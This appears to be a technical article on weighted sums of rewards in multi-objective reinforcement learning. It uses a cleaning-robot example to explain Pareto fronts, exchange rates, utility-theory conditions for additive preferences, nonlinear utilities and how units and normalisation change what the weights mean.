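# Weighted sums of rewards as a statement of user preferences: what the person who sets the weights must know

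## Several rewards, one set of weights: the setting and a worked example

Linear scalarisation is a method for telling an automated system how to trade off several objectives. A person gives each objective a number, its weight. The system multiplies its result on each objective by that weight, adds up the products and looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers use it to design machines, assign couriers to orders and build recommender systems. It is also the most common way to handle several goals in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The weights represent somebody's preference. If they are right, the system chooses the behaviour that this person would have picked from everything it could do. Whether they are right depends on how much the person who set them knew about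 the preference, the units of the objectives and what the system can achieve.

### Rewards, policies and value vectors

A reward is a number that a system receives after each step, measuring how good the step was. Much of reinforcement learning works with a single reward, but in most practical tasks people care about several things at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, where the operator wants plenty of electricity, enough water for the farms downstream and no floods on the lake shore. These aims conflict. To supply the farms in the irrigation season, the operator has to store water through winter and spring, and a fuller lake floods more easily. Wind farms have a similar conflict. Turning a turbine slightly out of the wind steers its wake away from the turbines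 behind it, which can raise the output of the whole farm but puts more strain on the turbine's parts. In both cases one action raises one reward and lowers another, and better software does not remove the conflict.

A policy is a rule that says what the system does in each situation. A deterministic policy prescribes the same action whenever the same situation comes up; a stochastic one chooses by chance, with set probabilities. To judge a policy, one lets it run and adds up each reward separately. Runs differ (the floor is dirtier on some days), so the figure of interest is the average total. The list of these averages, one per objective, is the policy's value vector. In symbols, if **r**₁ is the list of rewards after the first step, **r**₂ the list after the second, and so on,

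**V** = E[**r**₁ + γ·**r**₂ + γ²·**r**₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over runs and γ, the discount factor, is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. A task that ends after a limited time can do without the discount, and then **V** holds plain totals.

Take a cleaning robot with two objectives: to clean as much floor as possible and to use as little electricity as possible. Suppose it has just five policies, all deterministic, with these average results per run:

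| Policy | Area cleaned (m²) | Energy used (kWh) | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | (100, −2.0) |
| B | 80 | 1.0 | (80, −1.0) |
| C | 40 | 0.4 | (40, −0.4) |
| D (stays off) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| E | 60 | 0.75 | (60, −0.75) |

Energy is a cost, so it enters the value vector with a minus sign. That way a larger number is better in both places.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

With a single reward, one can rank any two policies by comparing their values. With several rewards, each policy has a vector of values, and only some pairs of vectors can be ranked without knowing how much each reward matters. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a buyer who wants a car that is cheap and fast. A BMW at 50,000 euros and 210 km/h is cheaper and faster than a Lincoln at 60,000 euros and 130 km/h, so the buyer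 can rule out the Lincoln without deciding how much speed is worth. A VW Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h is far cheaper than the BMW but also far slower, so which of the two is better depends on how much the buyer values speed.

The BMW's advantage over the Lincoln is called Pareto dominance. One value vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, **V** dominates **V′** when Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i and Vⱼ > V′ⱼ for some objective j. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no available policy dominates. From a point on the front, any gain on one objective requires a loss on another.

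The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1906 applied a similar idea to the welfare of the members of a society. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, found no mention of Pareto in the early mathematical papers on optimising several functions. Those papers used their own terms, which is why "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated" and "admissible" are all still used for the same idea.

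None of the robot's five policies dominates another. Ordered by area cleaned, they are D, C, E, B and A, and they use 0, 0.4, 0.75, 1.0 and 2.0 kWh respectively. In any pair, the policy that cleans more also uses more electricity, so each is better on one objective. All five therefore lie on the Pareto front, including D, which does nothing and uses no electricity. A sixth policy that kept retracing its path and needed 1.2 kWh to clean 60 m² would not be on the front, because B cleans more with less electricity and E cleans the same area with less.

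Whether an option is dominated depends on which objectives are listed. When Emmerich and Deutz add length as a third objective, for a buyer who wants a big car, nothing dominates the eight-metre Lincoln any more. The robot that retraces its path might be the quietest of the six, and a person who forgot to list noise would have wrongly discarded it. The definition uses only the value vector, both in Hayes and colleagues and in later work such as *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), so a merit with no entry in the vector cannot keep a policy on the front.

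### The weighted sum

Dominance leaves the robot's owner with five candidates and no way to choose. Choosing takes a utility function, which turns a value vector into one number expressing how good it is for the user. Linear scalarisation uses the simplest kind:

u(**V**) = w₁·V₁ + w₂·V₂ + … + wₘ·Vₘ

Here m is the number of objectives, and the weights w₁ to wₘ are non-negative and usually sum to one. Each weight is how much one unit of its objective adds to the score, so a weight can't be interpreted without knowing the unit.

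The rule that the weights sum to one is bookkeeping. If one multiplies all of them by the same positive number, every score changes by the same factor and the ranking of the policies stays as it was, a fact that *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) sets down as a lemma. Only the ratios between weights matter. With two objectives there is a single ratio to choose, and for the robot one can make it visible by dividing the whole score by the weight on area:

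score = area − λ·energy

λ is the weight on energy divided by the weight on area, so it is an exchange rate in square metres per kilowatt-hour. Setting λ = 30 means that the user would give up at most 30 m² of clean floor to save one kilowatt-hour. If the weights are scaled to sum to one, the same preference becomes about 0.03 for area and 0.97 for energy. The weight on energy is mostly this high because a kilowatt-hour is a large unit, rather than because the user cares much more about electricity than about clean floors.

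Much of the method's popularity comes from how easily it fits existing software. Because the score is a weighted sum and the value vector is a sum of rewards, the weights can be applied at every step instead of at the end. Suppose the robot cleans 2 m² in a minute and uses 0.025 kWh. With λ = 30, the merged reward for that minute is 2 − 30 × 0.025 = 1.25. Forty such minutes clean 80 m² and use 1.0 kWh, the same totals as policy B. Their merged rewards add up to 50, which equals the score computed from the totals, 80 − 30 × 1.0. The learning program therefore needs only the merged reward, and any single-objective method works on it unchanged. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states this as an equivalence with standard reinforcement learning, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists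 it first among the attractions of the weighted sum.

Hayes and colleagues point out that other utility functions lack this property. Suppose the user adds a bonus for any run that cleans more than 50 m². The value of a minute of cleaning then depends on how much the robot has already cleaned, and no fixed weights on that minute's area and energy can express that value.

The other reason to fix the weights in advance is that it takes less computation. The alternative is to compute many policies, spread along the whole front, and choose one afterwards. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a paper on recommendations that take healthiness into account, judges this typically infeasible for large catalogues and describes training one policy on a weighted reward as the most common choice in practice.

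Weighted sums came into reinforcement learning from optimisation, where writers usually trace them to a 1963 paper by the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh. *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (Geoffrion, 1967) contains much of the theory, including a proof that if a solution maximises a sum with positive weights, no feasible solution dominates it.

### Rewards, costs and the words "convex" and "concave"

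From here on, a larger number is always better. Much of the optimisation literature minimises costs instead, and changing the sign of every objective turns one kind of problem into the other. A Pareto front drawn with the same curve is called convex in one literature and concave in the other, which confuses readers who move between them.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) gives as its example of a concave front a curve that runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bulges away from the origin, passing through (0.5, 0.625). The front is called concave because the axes show costs and the curve's second derivative is negative. With equal weights on the two costs, the middle point adds up to 1.125 and each end to 1, so minimising the sum selects an end, and changing the weights can only change which end is selected.

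If the same axes measure rewards, the middle point scores 1.125 and each end scores 1, and reinforcement learning researchers would call the front convex. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word this way for one version of Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches. In the convex version, weighted sums can in principle find every solution on the front.

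Despite the change of sign, weights miss the concave parts of the front in both literatures, and *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) calls this a fundamental disadvantage of linear scalarisation. On a plot of rewards, a concave part looks like a dent, and the robot's policy E lies in a shallow one. The word "concave" can also mislead in Geoffrion's memorandum, which maximises, because there it describes the objective functions rather than the front, and concave functions are the favourable case.

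### User, specifier and system

The user is the person whose preference counts, here the householder, who pays for the electricity and walks on the floor. The specifier states that preference in a form the system can use, which for the robot means choosing λ. The specifier may be the householder or an engineer at the manufacturer who has never seen the house. The system takes λ as given and searches for the policy with the highest score.

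In the reservoir case, the user is a government and the specifier is a team of engineers. Hayes and colleagues object to this arrangement for decisions of any importance. The engineers must assume what the government prefers and also guess how the dam's operation will respond to the numbers they choose. Predicting that response is hard even for someone who knows the preference perfectly. For example, doubling the reward for electricity may not double the electricity produced.

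In *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a manager states in ordinary language what the plan should achieve, a language model translates the request into weights or other parameters, and a conventional solver optimises the plan. One trial used past courier assignments from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Ceyhan also gives an inequality stating that the best outcome the user can obtain this way is at most as good as the best feasible outcome, because the specifier can choose only among the scoring formulas that the solver accepts. The obtainable outcome is worse if none of those formulas leads to the outcome the user would like most.

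A stronger optimiser can reduce the system's mistakes but not the specifier's. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats the scalarisation function as part of the problem definition, so λ is given to the system, as the floor plan is. If the householder would give up 20 m² per kilowatt-hour and the engineer wrote 60, a stronger optimiser only comes closer to the maximum of the wrong score.

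Keeping the value vector next to the score makes it easier to tell whether a mistake came from the system's predictions or from the weights. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single merged reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected score by 3.451. With separate values, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner has found an error in the predictions if they think that estimate is too high, or in the weights if they accept it but would gladly have run that risk to save the vase.

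## Does a constant exchange rate describe what the user wants?

By setting λ = 30, the specifier claims that the householder would give up as much as 3 m² of clean floor to save a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, whether the robot has cleaned 5 m² or 95 m² and whether it is quiet or loud. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) reduce the choice between conflicting objectives to the question of how much of one objective a person would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. A weighted sum describes the person's preferences correctly only if that amount is the same in every situation.

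### When separate scores can be added

The textbook belongs to multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis that studies when separate scores for separate objectives can represent a person's preferences. Its central condition is preferential independence, which Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, defines for pairs of objectives. A pair is preferentially independent of the other objectives if a person ranks combinations of the two in the same order at every fixed level of the others. If noise is a third objective, the condition requires the householder to trade area against electricity in the same way for a quiet robot as for a loud one. Meals are a familiar exception. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, observe that most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so a score for the wine alone cannot represent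 their preferences.

If the condition holds for all groups of objectives, and there are at least three objectives, one can represent the preference by an additive function, apart from some technical requirements:

v(**V**) = v₁(V₁) + v₂(V₂) + … + vₘ(Vₘ)

*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022) confirms that independence is enough for this additive form. Each vᵢ in it may be a curve, but a weighted sum requires every vᵢ to be a straight line. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a consultant choosing an office would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 per cent. Starting from 78 per cent, the share would have to rise to 88 for the consultant to accept another five minutes. An additive function can represent these preferences with a curve for client access that flattens as the share rises, but a constant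 exchange rate can't.

Uncertainty brings in a further condition. Keeney compares a project that will certainly kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all of them or none. The average loss is the same, so a weighted sum scores the projects equally, yet Keeney expects most people to prefer the certain loss. For such gambles the theory uses utility independence: a person's preferences among gambles on one objective do not depend on the level of the others. Keeney shows that if each of two objectives is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have the form

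u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + k₁₂·u₁·u₂

where u₁ and u₂ score the objectives separately and the k's are constants. The function is additive only if k₁₂ is zero. A positive k₁₂ means that the person particularly wants both results to be good at once. Textbooks usually test for this by offering pairs of gambles; *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) replaces the gambles with two trade-off judgements, which suffice for any number of objectives.

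A specifier can put the conditions to the householder as four questions:

| Assumption | Question | Answer that a weighted sum requires |
|---|---|---|
| The rate does not depend on the level reached | The robot has cleaned 90 m². How much of that would you give up to save 0.1 kWh? What if it had cleaned 30 m²? | The same area both times |
| The rate does not depend on a third objective | Would your answers change if the robot were louder? | No |
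| Only the average matters | Would you rather have 50 m² cleaned every day, or a coin toss each day between 100 m² and nothing? | No preference |
| Good results need not coincide | One coin toss gives you either a clean floor and a low bill or a dirty floor and a high bill. Another gives you either a clean floor and a high bill or a dirty floor and a low bill. Which do you prefer? | No preference |

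A householder's two answers will rarely match exactly. A constant rate still roughly describes them if the householder would give up 3 m² in one case and 3.5 m² in the other, but not if the amounts are 15 m² and 1 m².

### Diminishing returns, minimums and fairness

Most people value the first units of a good more than later ones. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a person who would rather have three pairs of trousers than three jackets, but would rather have three of each than six pairs of trousers. No weighted sum can represent both preferences, because the first requires a higher weight on trousers and the second requires a higher weight on jackets. The preferences are still reasonable, and an additive function describes them well if the value of each extra item falls as the person gets more of it.

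The same difficulty arises in training language models, where developers often average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. Both total 1, although the first answer is dangerous. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) change the harmlessness score before adding it. They multiply any shortfall below a threshold by a penalty factor, and above the threshold they use a curve that flattens. In their best setting, the threshold is zero, the factor is two and the curve is a logarithm, so the dangerous answer drops to 4 − 6 = −2 while the other gets about 0.9.

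They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with and without the change and had a larger model judge the answers. Leaving out ties, the judge found the new version's answers less harmful in 75 per cent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 per cent. The penalty mattered more than the flattening, because without the penalty the model often dodged questions and became much less helpful. The evidence is limited to one small model and an automated judge. But the change takes little extra work, and it keeps the sum, giving up only the constant rate.

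A minimum requirement departs more sharply from a constant exchange rate. If a child in the house has a dust allergy, the householder may need at least 60 m² cleaned, and no electricity saving would make up for cleaning less. Once 60 m² is clean, even a small saving matters more than further cleaning. This householder would choose E, which uses the least electricity of the policies that clean 60 m², but no value of λ selects E.

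Fairness matters when the objectives belong to different people. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a self-driving taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. It starts in the first and has three intervals left before it must recharge. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one interval, and so does driving empty between neighbourhoods. The taxi can give three rides in the first neighbourhood, (3, 0); drive over and give two in the second, (0, 2); or give one ride in each, (1, 1).

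Suppose the user prefers (1, 1) because nobody is left out. With weights w₁ and w₂, the outcomes (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) score 3w₁, 2w₂ and w₁ + w₂. For (1, 1) to beat (3, 0), w₂ must exceed 2w₁. For it to beat (0, 2), w₁ must exceed w₂. Together these require w₁ > 2w₁, which is impossible for a nonnegative weight. The closest the specifier can get is w₂ = 1.5w₁, where (3, 0) and (0, 2) both score 3w₁ and (1, 1) scores 2.5w₁.

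Multiplying the two totals solves the problem, since the products are 0, 0 and 1 and (1, 1) wins. Economists call this score Nash social welfare and usually take a root of the product, which doesn't change the ranking. Peng and colleagues also simulated a taxi on a larger grid with two to five queues of passengers. A policy trained on equal weights scored zero on Nash welfare every time. With two queues, their own method scored 7.6, and a simple schedule that gave each queue a fixed share of the time scored 6.4. With five queues, the schedule also scored zero, and their method scored 2.3. They did not try unequal weights in the simulation, but no weights would have helped in the three-interval example.

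### Average results or single days

If the utility function is not a weighted sum, the specifier has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over days. Suppose the taxi chooses at random each morning, with probability 0.4 of (3, 0) and 0.6 of (0, 2). Over many days, each neighbourhood gets an average of 1.2 rides a day (0.4 × 3 and 0.6 × 2), but on any one day one of them gets none.

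Scalarised expected return applies the utility function to the averages. Expected scalarised return applies it to each run and averages the results. If **R** is the list of totals from one run, they are

scalarised expected return = u(E[**R**])

expected scalarised return = E[u(**R**)]

With the product as the utility function, the random policy scores 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 on the first criterion, beating the fixed policy (1, 1), which scores 1. On the second criterion, the random policy loses to (1, 1) because its product is zero every day, so it scores 0. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from recorded data, gives an example of the same pattern with two lopsided actions and a balanced one. The average totals from an even mixture of the lopsided actions have a product of 25, but the product in each single run is only 9. The balanced action always gives 16.

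For a weighted sum the choice makes no difference, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂] = w₁·E[R₁] + w₂·E[R₂]

With both weights at 0.5, the random taxi scores 1.5 on the days it serves the first neighbourhood and 1.0 on the others, which averages 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2. Applying the weights to the two average rewards gives 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2, also 1.2. Because the two methods agree, a specifier who uses weights never has to ask which criterion the user has in mind, and may never find out that the user cares about single days.

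Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones and the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be judged separately. Medical treatment also has to be judged by each individual result, because a patient who goes through a treatment once gets no benefit from the average patient's result.

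Some effects occur on a timescale shorter than a run. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that many light bumps to a car do not add up to one severe crash, so in that case the utility function should be applied to each step. They also show that one problem can involve several timescales. In their example, three workers share three tasks with toxic substances, and the harm to a worker rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. On average, the most skilled worker takes in 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, which is safe for a day but comes to 525 over a 30-day month. If the next most skilled worker takes over for some days, they take in 28 on each of those days. A schedule planned around only one limit therefore exceeds the other. With a linear utility, all these timescales again give the same answer, so a weighted sum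 would not reflect either danger.

### What a non-linear utility costs

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the reward for the next step and the value of whatever situation follows. This requires rewards that add up step by step. They don't under a non-linear utility, as with the bonus for cleaning more than 50 m², so rewards already earned can change which option is better. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the user wants a high product of two rewards and the system can go on to earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, the first option is better, with a product of 1 against 0. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second option is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

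The policy may therefore need to remember what it has earned. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a simple example. The first step brings a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, and then the system chooses between the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two totals. A policy that remembers the first reward picks the other one and gets (4, 4), for a utility of 4 every time. A policy that sees only the current situation picks the wrong reward half the time, so its utility averages 2. The usual remedy is an augmented state, which adds the rewards earned so far to the description of the situation.

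With an augmented state, one can turn the utility back into rewards for single steps. At each step, Kim and colleagues reward the system with the utility of its totals after the step minus their utility before it. These differences add up to the utility of the whole run. The cleaning robot would get its entire bonus in the minute when it passes 50 m². If the utility is linear, the difference does not depend on past rewards, so the state does not need to be augmented.

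Vamplew and Foale noticed something earlier work had overlooked, that a system with an augmented state must keep measuring rewards after deployment, even if its policy is fixed. An ordinary system needs rewards only while it learns. The cleaning robot can keep measuring them easily because it can meter its own electricity and record where it has been. This is harder for robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids with the help of thermal cameras and motion sensors in a laboratory, because people may not want to install that equipment at home.

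A model that predicts the rewards can replace the sensors, but only if it is used from the start of training. In the minimal case, it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the policy could not base its next choice on the actual first reward. If the system also had a safe option worth (3, 3) in total, a policy without real measurements would do best to take it, but a policy trained with real measurements would not have learned to. This problem does not arise if the rewards so far are always the same in a given situation, or if they arrive only at the end. The second exception covers the language-model training above, where each answer gets its scores once it is complete.

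Optimising the utility of averages raises a different difficulty. Kim and colleagues explain that the value of an action then depends on what the policy achieves across all situations, so a program cannot improve the policy one situation at a time. The best policy may also be random, like the taxi's morning draw.

Replacing the weighted sum with another single reward doesn't help if that reward depends only on the current situation and action and has to rank all policies as the user would. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that whenever such a reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. Ranking all policies correctly is a strict requirement. If the reward only has to make one given policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation. But the person writing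 that reward would have to know the policy already, and the reward might rank the second-best policies wrongly, which matters because learning programs often stop short of the best policy.

### When a constant rate is accurate enough

Weighted sums can be defended in principle even when the rewards go to different people. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group's preference follows a utility function, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member expects the same utility from both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A user who cares about fairness can reject the indifference premise. For example, one coin toss might give both neighbourhoods two rides or both none, while another gives two rides to one neighbourhood and none to the other. Each neighbourhood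 expects one ride either way, but many people would prefer the first toss because both neighbourhoods get the same number of rides.

The practical case for a constant exchange rate is stronger. Hayes and colleagues note that utility is typically linear when the objectives are amounts of goods traded on an open market, because the total is price times quantity. Electricity fits this description as long as the tariff has no tiers, but clean floor fits it only if the householder could buy it by the square metre. If a cleaning service charged one cent per square metre and electricity cost 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, λ would be 30, and nobody would need to ask the householder for it. A common unit works equally well. If the robot reported electricity for driving and for suction separately, the exchange rate between them would be one.

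Without prices, a weighted sum can still be a good approximation. Keeney accepts additive functions even where the conditions hold only roughly, and suggests using different functions for different ranges of results if one is not enough. A better list of objectives also removes some violations of the conditions. For example, someone who likes pizza more than steak but doesn't want pizza two days running violates independence between today's meal and tomorrow's. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors would add variety as a separate objective.

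Errors in the system's estimates also tend to do less harm when the score is linear. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* gives an example with two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The user's utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first is below a threshold just above 8.5. If the system overestimates the first number of the second action by 0.5, it chooses that action expecting a utility of 6 and gets −94. With a weighted sum, overestimating an action's score by 0.5 could reduce the score achieved by at most 0.5.

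The available policies determine how much variation in the user's exchange rate a specifier can ignore. If the householder's rate varies between 25 and 40 m² per kilowatt-hour as the floor gets cleaner, they still prefer B to the robot's other four policies, and a constant rate of λ = 30 also selects B.

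## Units, scale and range: why reward values must be known before the weights are set

A householder whose exchange rate between area and energy is constant can still get a robot that runs the wrong policy, because the system receives the rate as weights, and the effect of a weight depends on the unit of its reward. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the rate and gives area and energy a weight of 0.5 each. With energy in kilowatt-hours, the robot runs policy A, which cleans the most and uses the most electricity. If a colleague later switches the meter to watt-hours without changing the weights, the robot stays off, because the energy figures are now 1,000 times larger.

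### How the unit changes the weight

For a reward with total V and weight w, and any positive number c,

w·(c·V) = (c·w)·V

Multiplying a reward by c therefore has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c. A kilowatt-hour is 1,000 watt-hours, so the new meter multiplies every energy figure by 1,000. The weights still look equal, but λ has risen from 1 to 1,000 m² per kilowatt-hour. Leaving out the common factor of 0.5, the scores are:

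| Policy | Score with energy in kWh (λ = 1) | Score with energy in Wh (λ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | −1,900 |
| B | 79 | −920 |
| E | 59.25 | −690 |
| C | 39.6 | −360 |
| D (stays off) | 0 | 0 |

When energy is measured in watt-hours, every policy that cleans anything scores below zero. The engineer would have to divide the weight on energy by 1,000 to restore the old behaviour. By contrast, adding a constant to an objective's total changes every policy's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

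The factors can be much larger than 1,000. In a portfolio example from *Industrial Workshop Problem2*, the variance of the return is around 0.01 and the trading cost around 10,000. If the investor considers the two equally important, the weight on variance must be a million times the weight on cost.

In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a vacuuming robot much like the one here. It receives a reward for each square foot it cleans and penalties for power use in kilowatt-hours and motor effort in newton-metres. They expect practitioners to need trial and error to find weights that make the robot prioritize cleaning over saving energy.

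### Knowing the exchange rate and knowing what is achievable

If the person setting the weights already knows the user's exchange rate, they only have to get the units right. For example, the λ of 30 based on market prices becomes 0.03 if the meter reports watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours. They can calculate either value without knowing how much the robot can clean or how much electricity it uses.

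The rate also stays correct when the robot changes. If a new motor cut the consumption of policy A from 2.0 to 1.2 kWh, A would score 100 − 30 × 1.2 = 64 against 50 for B, and the robot would switch from B to A. A householder who would give up 30 m² to save one kilowatt-hour wants this switch, so the weight can stay the same. But if the rate varies with the level of cleanliness, the specifier has to know roughly how clean the floor will end up.

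Without a rate, the specifier often starts from a judgement of importance. "Cleaning and saving electricity are equally important" does not determine λ, because weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the statement equally well whether energy is measured in kilowatt-hours or watt-hours. It does determine λ if it means that the householder values going from the worst to the best achievable area as much as going from the worst to the best achievable energy use. The robot's policies clean between 0 and 100 m² and use between 0 and 2 kWh, so 100 m² is worth as much as 2 kWh, and λ is 50. These ranges depend on the robot, and the householder may not know them. People also often pay little attention to an objective's range when asked how important the objective is.

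Someone who sets weights to get a particular outcome needs the same kind of knowledge. Suppose the robot runs A with λ = 1 and the householder wants it to use half as much electricity. Doubling the weight on energy, or even multiplying it by ten, changes nothing. A scores 100 − 2λ and B scores 80 − λ, so B overtakes A only when λ exceeds 20. The householder can work out that threshold only by knowing what both policies achieve. This is why Hayes and colleagues call weights set in advance educated guesses.

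So specifiers who lack an exchange rate need to know what is achievable, and most specifiers lack one because few objectives have a market price. Motor effort, measured in newton-metres, has none, and the score that a model assigns to the helpfulness of an answer has no natural unit. According to Hayes and colleagues, wind farm operators often set the weights on power and mechanical load from their own expertise, although the link between control actions, loads and later costs is still an open problem. Abdolmaleki and colleagues conclude that choosing reasonable weights requires familiarity with the size of each reward. They propose replacing weights with limits on each objective's influence that do not depend on reward size.

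### Dividing by the range

The usual remedy for differences in scale is normalisation. The commonest version uses the range:

normalised Vᵢ = (Vᵢ − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

The worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. Subtracting the worst value does not affect the ranking of the policies, so only the division matters. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) applies this to two costs of a road, turning the user's weights into weights in the original units by dividing each by its objective's range. For the robot, the conversion is

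λ = (weight on energy / weight on area) × (range of area / range of energy)

Equal weights with ranges of 100 m² and 2 kWh give λ = 50. B then scores 30, E 22.5, C 20, and A and D 0, so the robot runs B. The choice of unit no longer matters, because switching to watt-hours multiplies both the energy figures and their range by 1,000.

The choice of range matters a great deal, however. An engineer who doesn't know that the robot never uses more than 2 kWh might take the battery's capacity of 10 kWh as the range. Equal weights then give λ = 10, and A wins with 80 against 70 for B. Other reasonable choices give other rates:

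| What the specifier counts as the range | Area (m²) | Energy (kWh) | λ from equal weights | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five policies | 100 | 2 | 50 | B |
| All except D, since a robot that stays off is useless | 60 | 1.6 | 37.5 | B |
| Battery capacity for energy | 100 | 10 | 10 | A |
| All five policies and a new turbo mode (102 m² for 6 kWh) | 102 | 6 | 17 | A |

The turbo mode is the most troubling case because the robot would never use it, as it scores 0, yet its availability widens the energy range and switches the robot from B to A. An unwanted option can't have this effect if the specifier states λ directly.

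Normalisation can also harm a specifier who knows the exchange rate. Suppose the engineer knows that λ is 30 and enters weights of 1 and 30 into software that divides each objective by its range. The effective rate is 30 × 50 = 1,500, and the robot stays off. To get a rate of 30, the engineer would have to enter 1 and 0.6, which requires knowing both ranges.

Users can't safely assume that software normalises, or that it doesn't. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, list ten earlier studies of algorithms that search near an outcome the user asks for. Four measure closeness after normalising and six in the original units. In one test problem with two costs, the Pareto front is a straight line from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0), and the user asks for (0.4, 6). The closest solution is (0, 5) in the original units but (0.15, 3.5) after normalising. Mogami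 and Tanabe warn that a user who doesn't know which method the software uses may get solutions far from what they expected and blame the algorithm.

### Estimating the range before training

To normalise rewards by range before training, the person setting the weights needs the best and worst values of policies that training has not yet produced. Mogami and Tanabe note that these values are unknown in real applications, so algorithms have to use estimates. In their experiments, poor estimates made it hard to find the solutions the user wanted, even when both objectives started on the same scale.

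One way to get the range is to train a separate policy for each objective first. Training the robot for area alone produces A and training it for energy alone produces D, and these two policies give both ends of both ranges. This takes two extra training runs. With three or more objetives, training one policy per objective may not be enough, because an objective's worst value on the Pareto front can belong to a compromise that none of these runs produces. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) therefore computes the best value of each objective exactly and only approximates the worst.

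Looking at a few examples takes less work. *MOON-RL* (2026) used a small set of feasible designs to choose simple multipliers that brought the objectives to similar sizes. For one problem, it multiplied one objective by 0.1 and the other by 20. These multipliers stay fixed, so the exchange rate does too, but they suit the finished system only if the sample resembles the designs that optimisation finds.

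The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, can replace the range. It does not require the extreme values, but the objectives must vary as much in the sample as they do among the options. If each of the robot's five policies is counted once, the standard deviations are 34.4 m² and 0.675 kWh, so equal weights give λ = 51, almost the same as with the range. A system in training does not sample its options so evenly. Suppose the robot has settled on B and normalises by the standard deviations of its recent runs. It cleans nearly the same area every day, so the standard deviation for area is only 2 m², while thick carpets and dirt raise the one for energy use to 0.2 kWh. Equal weights now give λ = 10, which favours A, although neither the householder's preference nor the robot's options have changed.

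Running estimates update the range during training, so no separate measurement is needed. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the lowest and highest returns observed so far. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) sets the worst value at zero and uses the best value found so far as the other end. The exchange rate then depends on what the system has found. If the robot has tried D, C, E and B but not A, its ranges are 80 m² and 1 kWh, and equal weights give λ = 80. At that rate C scores 8 and the other three score 0, so training favours C. Once the robot tries A, the ranges grow to 100 m² and 2 kWh, λ falls to 50, and B becomes the best policy.

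*GraphAllocBench* says that a moving range may make training less stable but reports that the system eventually learned the best behaviour. The robot could do worse, because at λ = 80 policy A would score −60. Training would then steer the robot away from policy A, even though finding it would correct the range.

### Several rewards in language-model training

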